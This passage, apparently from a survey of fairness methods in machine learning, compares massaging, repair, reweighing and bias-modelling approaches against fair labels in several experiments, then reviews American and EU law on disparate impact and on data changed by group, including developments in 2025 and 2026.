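Isley and colleagues also tested orthogonalisation, which has the same goal as the repair. It removes whatever in the embeddings is correlated with gender. If it succeeds completely, every admissions rule based on them admits men and women at equal rates, as it would with fully repaired data. Isley and colleagues object that this penalises the better-qualified group if there is one. The orthogonalised models admitted weaker students than their own method did. They think this is probably because the models disregarded differences between male and female applicants that mattered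 for the decision. In the fair world framework, removing group information assumes equal rates overall.

Deleting names, pronouns and other clues before calculating the embeddings did not remove the information about gender either. Given a man and a woman, a model could still tell which was which 81.3 percent of the time.

For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria for what should count, such as coursework, work experience and letters of recommendation. Language models then scored each application on these criteria. Given the scores of a man and a woman, a model could tell which was which only 61.7 percent of the time. Models trained on the scores showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped the applicant's gender, and they admitted the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of b.

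This method also fails to remove bias against a trait that is on the list. When Isley and colleagues changed the scores to favour economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, swapping genders still revealed no bias. But the quality of admitted students fell as the advantage grew, because field of study was one of the model's inputs. Removing it would solve that problem only if field of study is irrelevant, which the staff who write the criteria have to decide.

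### When the label measures the wrong thing

Sometimes every label accurately records something other than what the user cares about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The aim is to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicts what their care will cost. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

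Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected people with a risk score above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

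An audit of selection rates alone would have found no bias against Black patients. They made up 12 percent of the records and 17.7 percent of the people above the threshold, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients, and selection by need would have raised their share of the people above the threshold to 46.5 percent. Massaging or repair that equalised the selection rates would instead have lowered that share to 12 percent.

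Checking accuracy would not have helped either, because the algorithm predicted cost equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes. Cost is also a natural choice of label because it correlates strongly with need. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers considered the choice reasonable in some ways and thought this made this kind of bias especially pernicious. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes the case as a mismatch between what the algorithm should predict and what it does predict, which ordinary validity tests would have missed.

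The remedy is to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic illnesses. The hospital's records already contained it.

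## Experiments that score these methods against fair labels

Researchers can test whether a method recovers the fair decisions only if they know what those decisions are. Kamiran and Calders, like most researchers after them, measured accuracy against the recorded labels, which penalises a method for correcting those labels.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and half of each group are qualified. The employer hires every qualified man but rejects 30 of the 50 qualified women. Two classifiers then score as follows:

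| Classifier | Discrimination score | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on fair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the qualified men and no women | 50 points | 90% | 75% |
| Accepts everyone who is qualified | 0 points | 85% | 100% |

On the recorded labels, closing the gap seems to cost 5 points of accuracy. On the fair labels it gains 25.

The standard data sets make the problem worse, because nobody knows what bias they contain. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) point out in *No evaluation without fair representation* that the three most popular ones, Census Income, COMPAS and German credit, have all drawn serious criticism. If a method does well on such data, it is hard to say why, or whether it would do well elsewhere. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) list reasons to doubt the COMPAS labels in *Unlocking Fairness*. The records come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014 and reflect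 how the police worked there. The label covers only two years and treats anyone the police did not catch as not having reoffended.

Researchers get fair labels to test against in three ways. They simulate them, collect biased judgements about people whose real outcome they know, or take records that look nearly fair and add bias. All three are rare. Legast and colleagues list nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods, and only two of them used data with both biased and fair labels.

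### Simulated labels

Wick and colleagues simulated data modelled on COMPAS. They made the fair labels independent of the protected attribute, then produced a biased version with a random process of adjustable strength. They trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced equal selection rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the fair labels.

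If the fair selection rates are equal across groups, a classifier that selects the groups at different rates must have at least one rate wrong. But equal rates do not guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that decides at random also selects the groups at equal rates.

They also tried a training penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions for people without labels. It overcame label bias, as other fairness methods did, but it was the only one that also overcame selection bias in the training data, because the unlabelled records included the kinds of people missing from the labelled ones.

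Simulated bias is only as realistic as the process that generates it, and researchers who design both a method and its test data may build the same assumptions into both.

### Students judged by strangers

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, replaced the simulated bias with human bias. They started from records of 856 high-school students, half of them girls, covering their study habits, free time and the result of an exam. They treated the exam result as the fair label because every student had sat the exam and teachers usually mark to a fixed scheme. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the full account.

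The biased labels came from volunteers' guesses. Each volunteer ranked eight students and predicted their grades, given eight attributes and a name that revealed each student's sex. Some volunteers had first seen material that suggested boys do worse, such as two example boys with low grades beside a girl with a high one. The researchers expected a bias against boys because volunteers in a pilot study had given some profiles a lower grade when the name was a boy's.

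In the version of the labels that they used for testing, the two lowest-ranked students of each eight fail, the two highest pass, and the other four keep their exam result:

| | Passed the exam | Biased label "pass" | Passed, but labelled "fail" | Failed, but labelled "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 428 girls | 361 (84%) | 324 (76%) | 54 | 17 |
| 428 boys | 346 (81%) | 248 (58%) | 105 | 7 |

The 3.5-point gap in the exam results grows to almost 18 points. Some of the bias concerns habits rather than sex. Volunteers often wrongly failed students who studied for less than two hours a week, and 184 of those 272 students were boys. Among the heaviest drinkers, volunteers wrongly failed a slightly larger share of girls than boys.

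Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels using four methods. Two were massaging and the nearest-neighbour relabelling of Luong, Ruggieri and Turini. The other two change the training algorithm. One maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint, and the other, called reduction, retrains repeatedly with different weights on the errors. Massaging and reduction looked effective when scored on the biased labels. They still narrowed the gap between boys and girls when scored on the exam results, but Lenders reports that they lowered accuracy and calls this window dressing. This is not quite consistent with the same account's description of the untreated classifier as the worst on both measures. The nearest-neighbour method did well on the exam results when combined with logistic regression, though its success depended on the classifier.

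The table above suggests that massaging struggles here because the volunteers were too harsh overall and massaging doesn't change the total number of passes. On the full data, M is 38, so massaging passes 38 more boys and fails 38 more girls. The volunteers had wrongly failed 105 boys but wrongly passed only 17 girls. Even with a perfect ranker, massaging would therefore fail at least 21 girls who deserved to pass, and the number of wrong labels would drop only from 183 to 149.

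Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, reused the student data to compare fairness methods, using a neural network as the classifier and averaging over five random splits. On the biased labels, they found the familiar trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the exam results, accuracy instead rose as the gap shrank, and the methods with the better trade-off on biased labels did worse. They did not test massaging, and the method they call label flipping comes from research on correcting random errors in labels.

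This dataset is small, and accuracy is a weak measure on it. Since 83 percent of the students passed the exam, a classifier that passes everyone is 83 percent accurate on the fair labels and has no gap between boys and girls. Any method that makes a classifier more lenient towards boys is therefore likely to raise accuracy and narrow the gap, whether or not it picks the right boys. Lenders also warns that the exam results are fair only in a limited sense, since some students may have had private lessons.

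### Adding a known bias to nearly fair data

Legast, Calders and Fouss, the second of whom is one of the inventors of massaging, took the third route. They first described it in a workshop paper, *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), which covers massaging, reweighing and deleting the protected attribute. The longer *No evaluation without fair representation* tests eight methods. It starts from four data sets in which men and women have almost the same rate of favourable labels, here a pass in a course, and treats them as the fair world:

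| Data set | People | Disadvantaged group | Pass rate | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 649 | Boys, 41% | 85% | 5.7 points |
| The same, balanced by removing girls who passed | 532 | Boys, 50% | 81% | 0 |
| Open University, a science course | 7,040 | Men, 82% | 48% | 2.5 points |
| Open University, a social science course | 7,632 | Men, 12% | 49% | 2.6 points |

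To add label bias, Legast and colleagues lower the score behind each disadvantaged person's label:

biased score = score − β · (1 − A) · (half the range of scores) + random noise

The biased label is a pass if the biased score reaches the usual pass mark. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 takes 3 marks off every boy's grade, so a boy needs about 13 to pass and a girl needs 10. Apart from the effect of the noise, only boys not far above the pass mark lose a pass. Massaging changes the labels of people close to the border first, so it should work well on this form of label bias.

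They model selection bias by removing records, in three forms:

- **Random selection** removes a share of the disadvantaged group by chance, as when data about a group are hard to collect.
- **Self-selection** removes disadvantaged people with a higher probability the lower their score. It imitates women who apply for a job in a male-dominated field only if they are very well qualified.
- **Malicious selection** removes disadvantaged people who passed and favoured people who failed, as someone might do to make one group look worse.

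They varied the strength of each bias from 0 to 0.9, trained classifiers on the altered records and tested them on the original ones. They report the results for random forests, the most accurate and stable of their three kinds of classifier.

Without any correction, label bias greatly reduced both accuracy and fairness. Random selection did almost no harm, so the researchers left it out of the comparison of methods. The other two forms of selection bias also did little harm in the large data sets until the researchers deleted the attributes that best predicted a pass. The classifiers then relied on sex and became unfair.

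### Which method helped against which bias

Legast and colleagues compared three methods applied before training with five that change a trained classifier's predictions. One of the five is the post-training counterpart of massaging. It changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other group until their selection rates match. Two variants change uncertain predictions to equalise error rates instead. The last two also equalise error rates, one by changing predictions at random and the other by withholding information about randomly chosen people.

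| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Helped | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reweighing | Helped | Close to the fair result | Close to the fair result |
| Deleting the protected attribute | Helped | Close to the fair result | Close to the fair result |
| Uncertain predictions, equal selection rates | Close to the fair result | Harmful | Harmful |
| Uncertain predictions, equal true positive rates | Mixed | Mixed | Harmful |
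| Uncertain predictions, equal average error rates | Mixed | Mixed | No help |
| Random changes, equal error rates | No help | No help | No help |
| Withheld information | No help | Harmful | Harmful |

"Harmful" means the method added considerable unfairness, and "no help" means its effect was mostly neutral or negative. The ratings exclude the most extreme levels of bias.

Under label bias, massaging reduced the gaps in selection rates and error rates almost everywhere. It improved accuracy moderately at best and sometimes reduced it slightly. On the science course, where men are 82 percent of the students, it reduced accuracy a great deal. Massaging keeps the number of favourable labels fixed, which probably explains much of this loss, because a bias against most of the students pulls the overall pass rate far below the fair one. Changing uncertain predictions after training does not have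 to preserve the recorded total, and it gave the best results at moderate and high levels of label bias. But it requires A when making decisions, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

The result reverses under selection bias, because every label in the data is correct and massaging can only make labels wrong. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, half of each qualified, and selection bias removes 20 qualified women and 20 unqualified men. Of those who remain, 50 of 80 men and 30 of 80 women have favourable labels, so M is 10. Massaging gives 10 unqualified women a favourable label and takes it from 10 qualified men, which makes 20 correct labels wrong. Reweighing counts the 30 qualified women and the 30 unqualified men 1.33 times each and everyone else 0.8 times, which restores the original half-and-half split in both groups. In the experiments, massaging produced classifiers that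 discriminated against the favoured group, and on the science course the effect grew with the amount of bias.

Self-selection did even more damage to massaging. If 20 unqualified women stay away, the data show 50 of 80 women qualified against 50 of 100 men, so the disadvantaged group looks better than the other. The formula for M then gives a negative number, which is a sign that the user should stop. The version in the experiments still promoted the disadvantaged group and demoted the favoured one, which widened the disadvantaged group's lead. Some of this failure therefore comes from deciding in advance which group needs help.

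Deleting the protected attribute worked surprisingly well, given how little it achieved on Census Income. Legast and colleagues attribute this to their data, in which passing hardly depends on sex, and expect worse results where other attributes correlate more strongly with the protected one. They also acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of size, pass rate and group shares, because their data sets differ in all three.

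A user with only the biased data would have drawn the wrong conclusions. With label bias on the science course, massaging did well on the biased test labels, where the two methods that did best on the fair labels did poorly. With malicious selection, reweighing seemed to lower accuracy and fail to close the gap, although it improved both on the fair data. The methods that reduced the measured gap to zero did so by discriminating against women, the favoured group in that data set.

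### Wrong labels do more harm than missing people

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, reached a similar conclusion about the two kinds of bias with a different design. They removed a share of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed a share of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, on seven data sets that include two collections of medical images. They then measured the gap in true positive rates, meaning the shares of people with a favourable label whom the classifier accepts. Proxy strength in the table is the chance that a model can tell which of two people belongs to which group:

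| Data set | No added bias | 80% of the group missing | 20% of labels changed | 80% of labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, by sex | 8 points | 9 | 21 | 52 | 93% |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 9 | 40 | 99.8% |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 69% |
| US employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 68% |

Removing most of a group's records had little effect, while changing a fifth of its labels more than doubled the gap on Census Income. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of its labels changed, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn that this does not justify collecting less data about minorities. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled records to test classifiers rather than train them.

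Label bias did the most damage where other features were strong proxies for group membership, because a classifier that can recognise the disadvantaged group learns to reject its members. Without strong proxies, the classifier spreads the error over everybody. On the employment data, the true positive rate of the favoured group fell as well, so the small gap between the groups there partly reflects worse treatment of both.

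The test data in this study are fair only in the sense that the researchers added no bias to them. They are random samples of the original datasets, including Census Income, COMPAS and German credit, and they keep any bias those datasets already had. The study measures the damage that additional bias does, but it does not test massaging or repair.

### Modelling the bias itself

Massaging and reweighing use no information about how the bias arose. *ProbLog4Fairness* takes the opposite approach and asks the user to write the biasing process down as a short program of rules with probabilities. A neural network estimates h(x), the probability that someone with attributes x deserves the favourable label. The program then converts this into the probability of the recorded label:

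P(Y = 1 | x) = h(x) · (1 − p) + (1 − h(x)) · q

For each group, p is the chance that a deserved favourable label becomes unfavourable, and q is the chance of the reverse. Training adjusts h until the converted probabilities fit the records. Suppose 90 percent of the women with a certain record are qualified and the employer rejects 30 percent of qualified women. Then 63 percent of these women have the favourable label, and training can recover the 90 percent figure from that.

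On simulated data with known bias, this method came close to a classifier trained on the fair labels, in both accuracy and the gap. Massaging, deleting the protected attribute and using separate cut-offs generally closed the gap but were less accurate. On the student data, the method also predicted the exam results better than all three, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that are right with the share of real passes found. It did not match a classifier trained on the exam results, and the researchers suspect that their program leaves out other biases. When scored against the biased labels, the other methods again appeared to be better.

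The comparison is uneven because the program is given p and q and massaging is not. Users have to get these numbers from knowledge of the case or from a sample of people with both kinds of label. In the ranking-based student labels, p is 0.30 for boys and 0.15 for girls, and q is 0.09 for boys and 0.25 for girls, but calculating these values requires the exam results. Learning p, q and h together does not work because different combinations fit the records equally well. The numbers need not be exact, though. When the true bias was 0.3, the results were best with a guess of 0.3 and changed little for guesses close to it.

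### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Experiments on fair labels show that making a classifier fairer does not always reduce its accuracy. Many researchers have treated this trade-off as a fact, and Wick and colleagues quote a paper that says it always occurs. Legast and colleagues found that several methods improved both accuracy and every measure of fairness. They also found no conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates, or between treating groups equally and treating similar individuals alike.

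But in all of these experiments the fair labels had equal or nearly equal rates in both groups, so equalising the rates brought the classifier's predictions closer to the fair labels. If the fair rates differ, a classifier with equal selection rates must make some errors even when scored against perfect labels. In a simulation of this case in *ProbLog4Fairness*, massaging and the other standard methods pushed the gap between the groups to zero, while the program that described the bias kept the part of the gap that was real. Wick and colleagues say that the earlier results are sound and that users must judge which assumption fits their case.

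Under self-selection, massaging reduced accuracy and fairness even though the groups had almost equal rates of positive fair labels, because it equalised rates in data from which people were missing. The outcome depends on whether the gap between groups in the records is an error, and on whether that error lies in the labels or in which people were included.

### The repair remains largely untested

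None of the experiments by Lenders, Legast and colleagues or Ceccon and colleagues includes the repair method of Feldman and colleagues. *ProbLog4Fairness* cites the method but does not test it, although one of its simulations would have been a natural trial. In that simulation, the labels are right but the recorded attributes, which repair changes, are wrong for one group. This kind of error occurs, for example, when job stability is measured by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

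The closest thing to a test of disparate impact removal against fair labels is in *ABCFair*, which includes a method called Data Repairer that aims to remove the correlation between the protected attribute and the others. On the exam results, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared for the methods as a whole. On 1.1 million census records, which have only the recorded labels, the repairer reduced the largest difference between a group's average score and the overall average from 4.6 percent to under 3 percent with little loss of accuracy, but never to under 1 percent.

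The malicious selection example suggests what a proper test might find. It has 80 men, 50 of them qualified, and 80 women, 30 of them qualified. If a test score ranks the qualified above the rest, a full repair gives the same score to men and women who hold the same rank within their own sex. Then 20 unqualified women would get the same scores as 20 qualified men, and repair would fail on this example, as massaging does.

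## What the law makes of certificates and of data changed by group

The certificate of Feldman and colleagues covers only the impact ratio, but American courts consider much more, so an employer can lose a discrimination case with a ratio above 0.8 or win one with a ratio below 0.8. Massaging and repair raise a further problem because they change data according to people's sex or race, and treating someone differently because of sex or race is disparate treatment.

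### What a plaintiff has to prove

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, has contained rules for disparate-impact cases since 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by lawyers at the Justice Department, a claim goes through three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
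2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The impact ratio matters only in the first step, and even there it is not decisive. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to statistical significance. Suppose a large employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 male applicants and 4,700 of 10,000 female applicants. The ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries. If a small employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is only 0.7, but chance would often produce such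 a gap.

The parties can also dispute whom to compare. When a city hires firefighters for Brooklyn, the relevant population could be Brooklyn or all of New York, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. An auditor who tests a data set compares only the people in it. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition doesn't consider any broader population.

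### The threshold as a definition and as a screen

Watkins and colleagues object to researchers calling the impact ratio "disparate impact". The 1978 guidelines cover only employment, but Feldman and colleagues apply the threshold to any yes-or-no decision about any two groups. They also compare each group with the majority, while the guidelines compare it with the group that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 50 percent of Asian applicants, 40 percent of white ones and 36 percent of Black ones, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.72 under the guidelines and 0.9 under Feldman and colleagues' definition.

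The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. A lender that approves 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women has an impact ratio of about 0.95, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

The fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed had more than 600,000 downloads by February 2022, and most of them suggest the 80 percent threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applies it to false positive rates, which the guidelines do not cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn leaves the threshold out, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who took it from AIF360 instead.

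They criticise the repair for the same reason. It works the same way whether or not a test predicts job performance, but a court asks whether the test does. Changing the data until the ratio rises seems to make them fair if a low ratio is what makes them unfair.

The reply is that the threshold was meant to help agencies choose which employers to investigate, not to decide cases. Agencies with small staffs need a simple way to do this, and anyone can calculate a ratio. Watkins and colleagues accept that regulators use the rule this way out of court, and they leave enforcement out of their critique. A fixed ratio also has an advantage over a significance test, which flags trivial gaps once an employer has enough applicants. The rule is therefore defensible as a first check, and an employer with a valid certificate can expect to pass it at the selection rates the certificate covers. The employer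 with 20,000 applicants would pass it too, but could still face a lawsuit.

### Fairer models as legal alternatives

At the third step of a claim, a plaintiff can also use altered data to train a fairer model and present it as the alternative. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how legal scholars have come to treat the search for such models as a civil rights obligation. Watkins and colleagues write that, in lending, a bank has to use a workable model with less disparate impact if it finds one.

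Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, recommend comparing different types of model first, since this takes fewer resources than fine-tuning one type. They also report that in an earlier project they changed how mortgage models were trained. Racial disparities in approvals fell by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants fell by 20 percent, without a loss of accuracy. They are more cautious about changing labels, which they call potentially subjective and hard to do in practice.

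How much accuracy an alternative may lose depends on how strictly a court reads "equally effective". The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a plaintiff should fail whenever the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable. On that reading, even the 1.75 points of accuracy that preferential sampling lost on Census Income would probably rule it out.

### Ricci and the ban on adjusting scores

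The firefighters in one of Feldman and colleagues' data sets took exams for promotion in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment.

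The Court ruled that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the exams were job related and the city lacked strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. An employer who alters data only because the data failed the certificate test is in a similar position, with evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim and none for the other two. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the case creates a circularity that any repair of disparate impact has to address.

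In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. Congress ended this with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

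The repair starts with the same calculation, a person's rank within their own group. In the example with invented test scores, it adjusted every score by sex, so a single cut-off of 500 on the repaired scores amounted to original scores of 583 for women and 417 for men. If this is a hiring test, the repair appears to break the 1991 ban in two ways, by adjusting scores by sex and by in effect using different cut-offs for women and men. The law is less clear for attributes that are not test results, such as years of experience. The ban does not cover lending or university admissions, where other laws apply.

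Massaging is easier to defend on this point. It changes the labels of people in old records, whose jobs and loans do not depend on the change, and the finished classifier gives a man and a woman with identical attributes the same prediction. The employer does not adjust any applicant's score by sex. But it still used sex to produce the classifier, in order to change how many men and women the classifier selects.

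### Is it lawful to use the protected attribute in training?

Legal scholars disagree about how broadly *Ricci* applies. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn that correcting an algorithm's results after seeing their racial effect could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision. They advise designers to build fairness in before anyone uses the algorithm. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, reads the case more narrowly, because New Haven acted against identifiable people who had already taken the exam. In Kim's view, an employer may still revise an algorithm for future applicants. The Court wrote that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Both readings favour massaging the training data over changing applicants' values.

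The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It argues that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group that loses by it. Massaging by race has that purpose, since the formula for M starts from the gap between the groups. An employer could answer that it is correcting false labels, not favouring anyone, but it would need evidence that the labels are false. The calculation of M provides none, because it treats the whole gap as an error.

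Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), computer scientists who favour using the protected attribute openly, criticise methods that use it only in training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* argues that such methods still treat the groups differently, but indirectly, through proxies. In its example, a hiring model learns to reward long hair because women have it more often, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women. The paper concludes that separate cut-offs for each group achieve the same balance with less loss of accuracy, but the 1991 ban forbids them in American hiring tests.

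An employer might also defend massaging as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed some such plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on these plans in June 2026, but the withdrawal does not reverse the two decisions, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have undermined those decisions.

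### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which cover programmes that receive federal money.

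The Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion on June 9, 2026, in reply to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It argues that liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers towards racial quotas, and that the 1978 guidelines are therefore unconstitutional. It accepts disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, and proposes three limits:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
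- The plaintiff must prove that this particular practice caused the gap.
- The plaintiff must prove that an equally effective alternative with less impact exists.

The opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job related. Employees successfully challenged a diploma requirement of that kind in the Duke Power case. The Office of Legal Counsel attributes the result to the serious risk of intentional discrimination at the company, although the lower courts had found no such intent.

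Other agencies followed. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory solely because of their unequal effects, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively force companies to take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

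The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the rescission to the White House for review. The existing rules remain in effect until the process is complete, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026).

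Changes to record-keeping may matter even more for the methods of Feldman and of Kamiran and Calders, because all of them require data on who belongs to which group. Seyfarth reports that the EEOC also plans to drop the requirement to keep records for assessing the impact of selection procedures. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* that the commission voted two to one in December 2026 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers. Without such records, an auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio or a BER.

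### What remains in American law

An agency cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions. Applicants can sue without the EEOC's support, and judges do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* concludes that the opinion is "not an obituary" for disparate-impact law. The courts may still limit disparate-impact liability themselves. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel bases much of its argument on that decision.

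The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job seekers over 40 to proceed together against Workday, whose software screens applicants, with a claim that its algorithms had a disparate impact on older people. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII also applies to AI screening tools. Burrows thinks the test for a machine that scores résumés is the same as for any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

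Some states and cities have their own rules. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit and publish the impact ratios, but it sets no pass mark. Since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Several states also collect workforce data themselves. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60 year old workforce demographic reporting requirements* lists California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, along with New York City, and the firm expects others to follow.

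### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to look for bias in their data and reduce it. The Act does not specify how, as Ceccon and colleagues point out. It therefore does not require or endorse a particular threshold, and a certificate based on the four-fifths rule has no special standing under it.

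To find bias against an ethnic group, a provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process such data, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception where processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias, and it may not share them with other parties. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

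In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to systems that are not high-risk, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it. During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states insisted on keeping the condition of strict necessity. The amendment took effect in July 2026. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for those used in hiring and credit scoring.

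The exception suits massaging better than repair. With massaging, a provider can use ethnicity once to change the labels, then train the classifier and delete the column. Repair by ethnic group requires the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the classifier is in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the correction is done.
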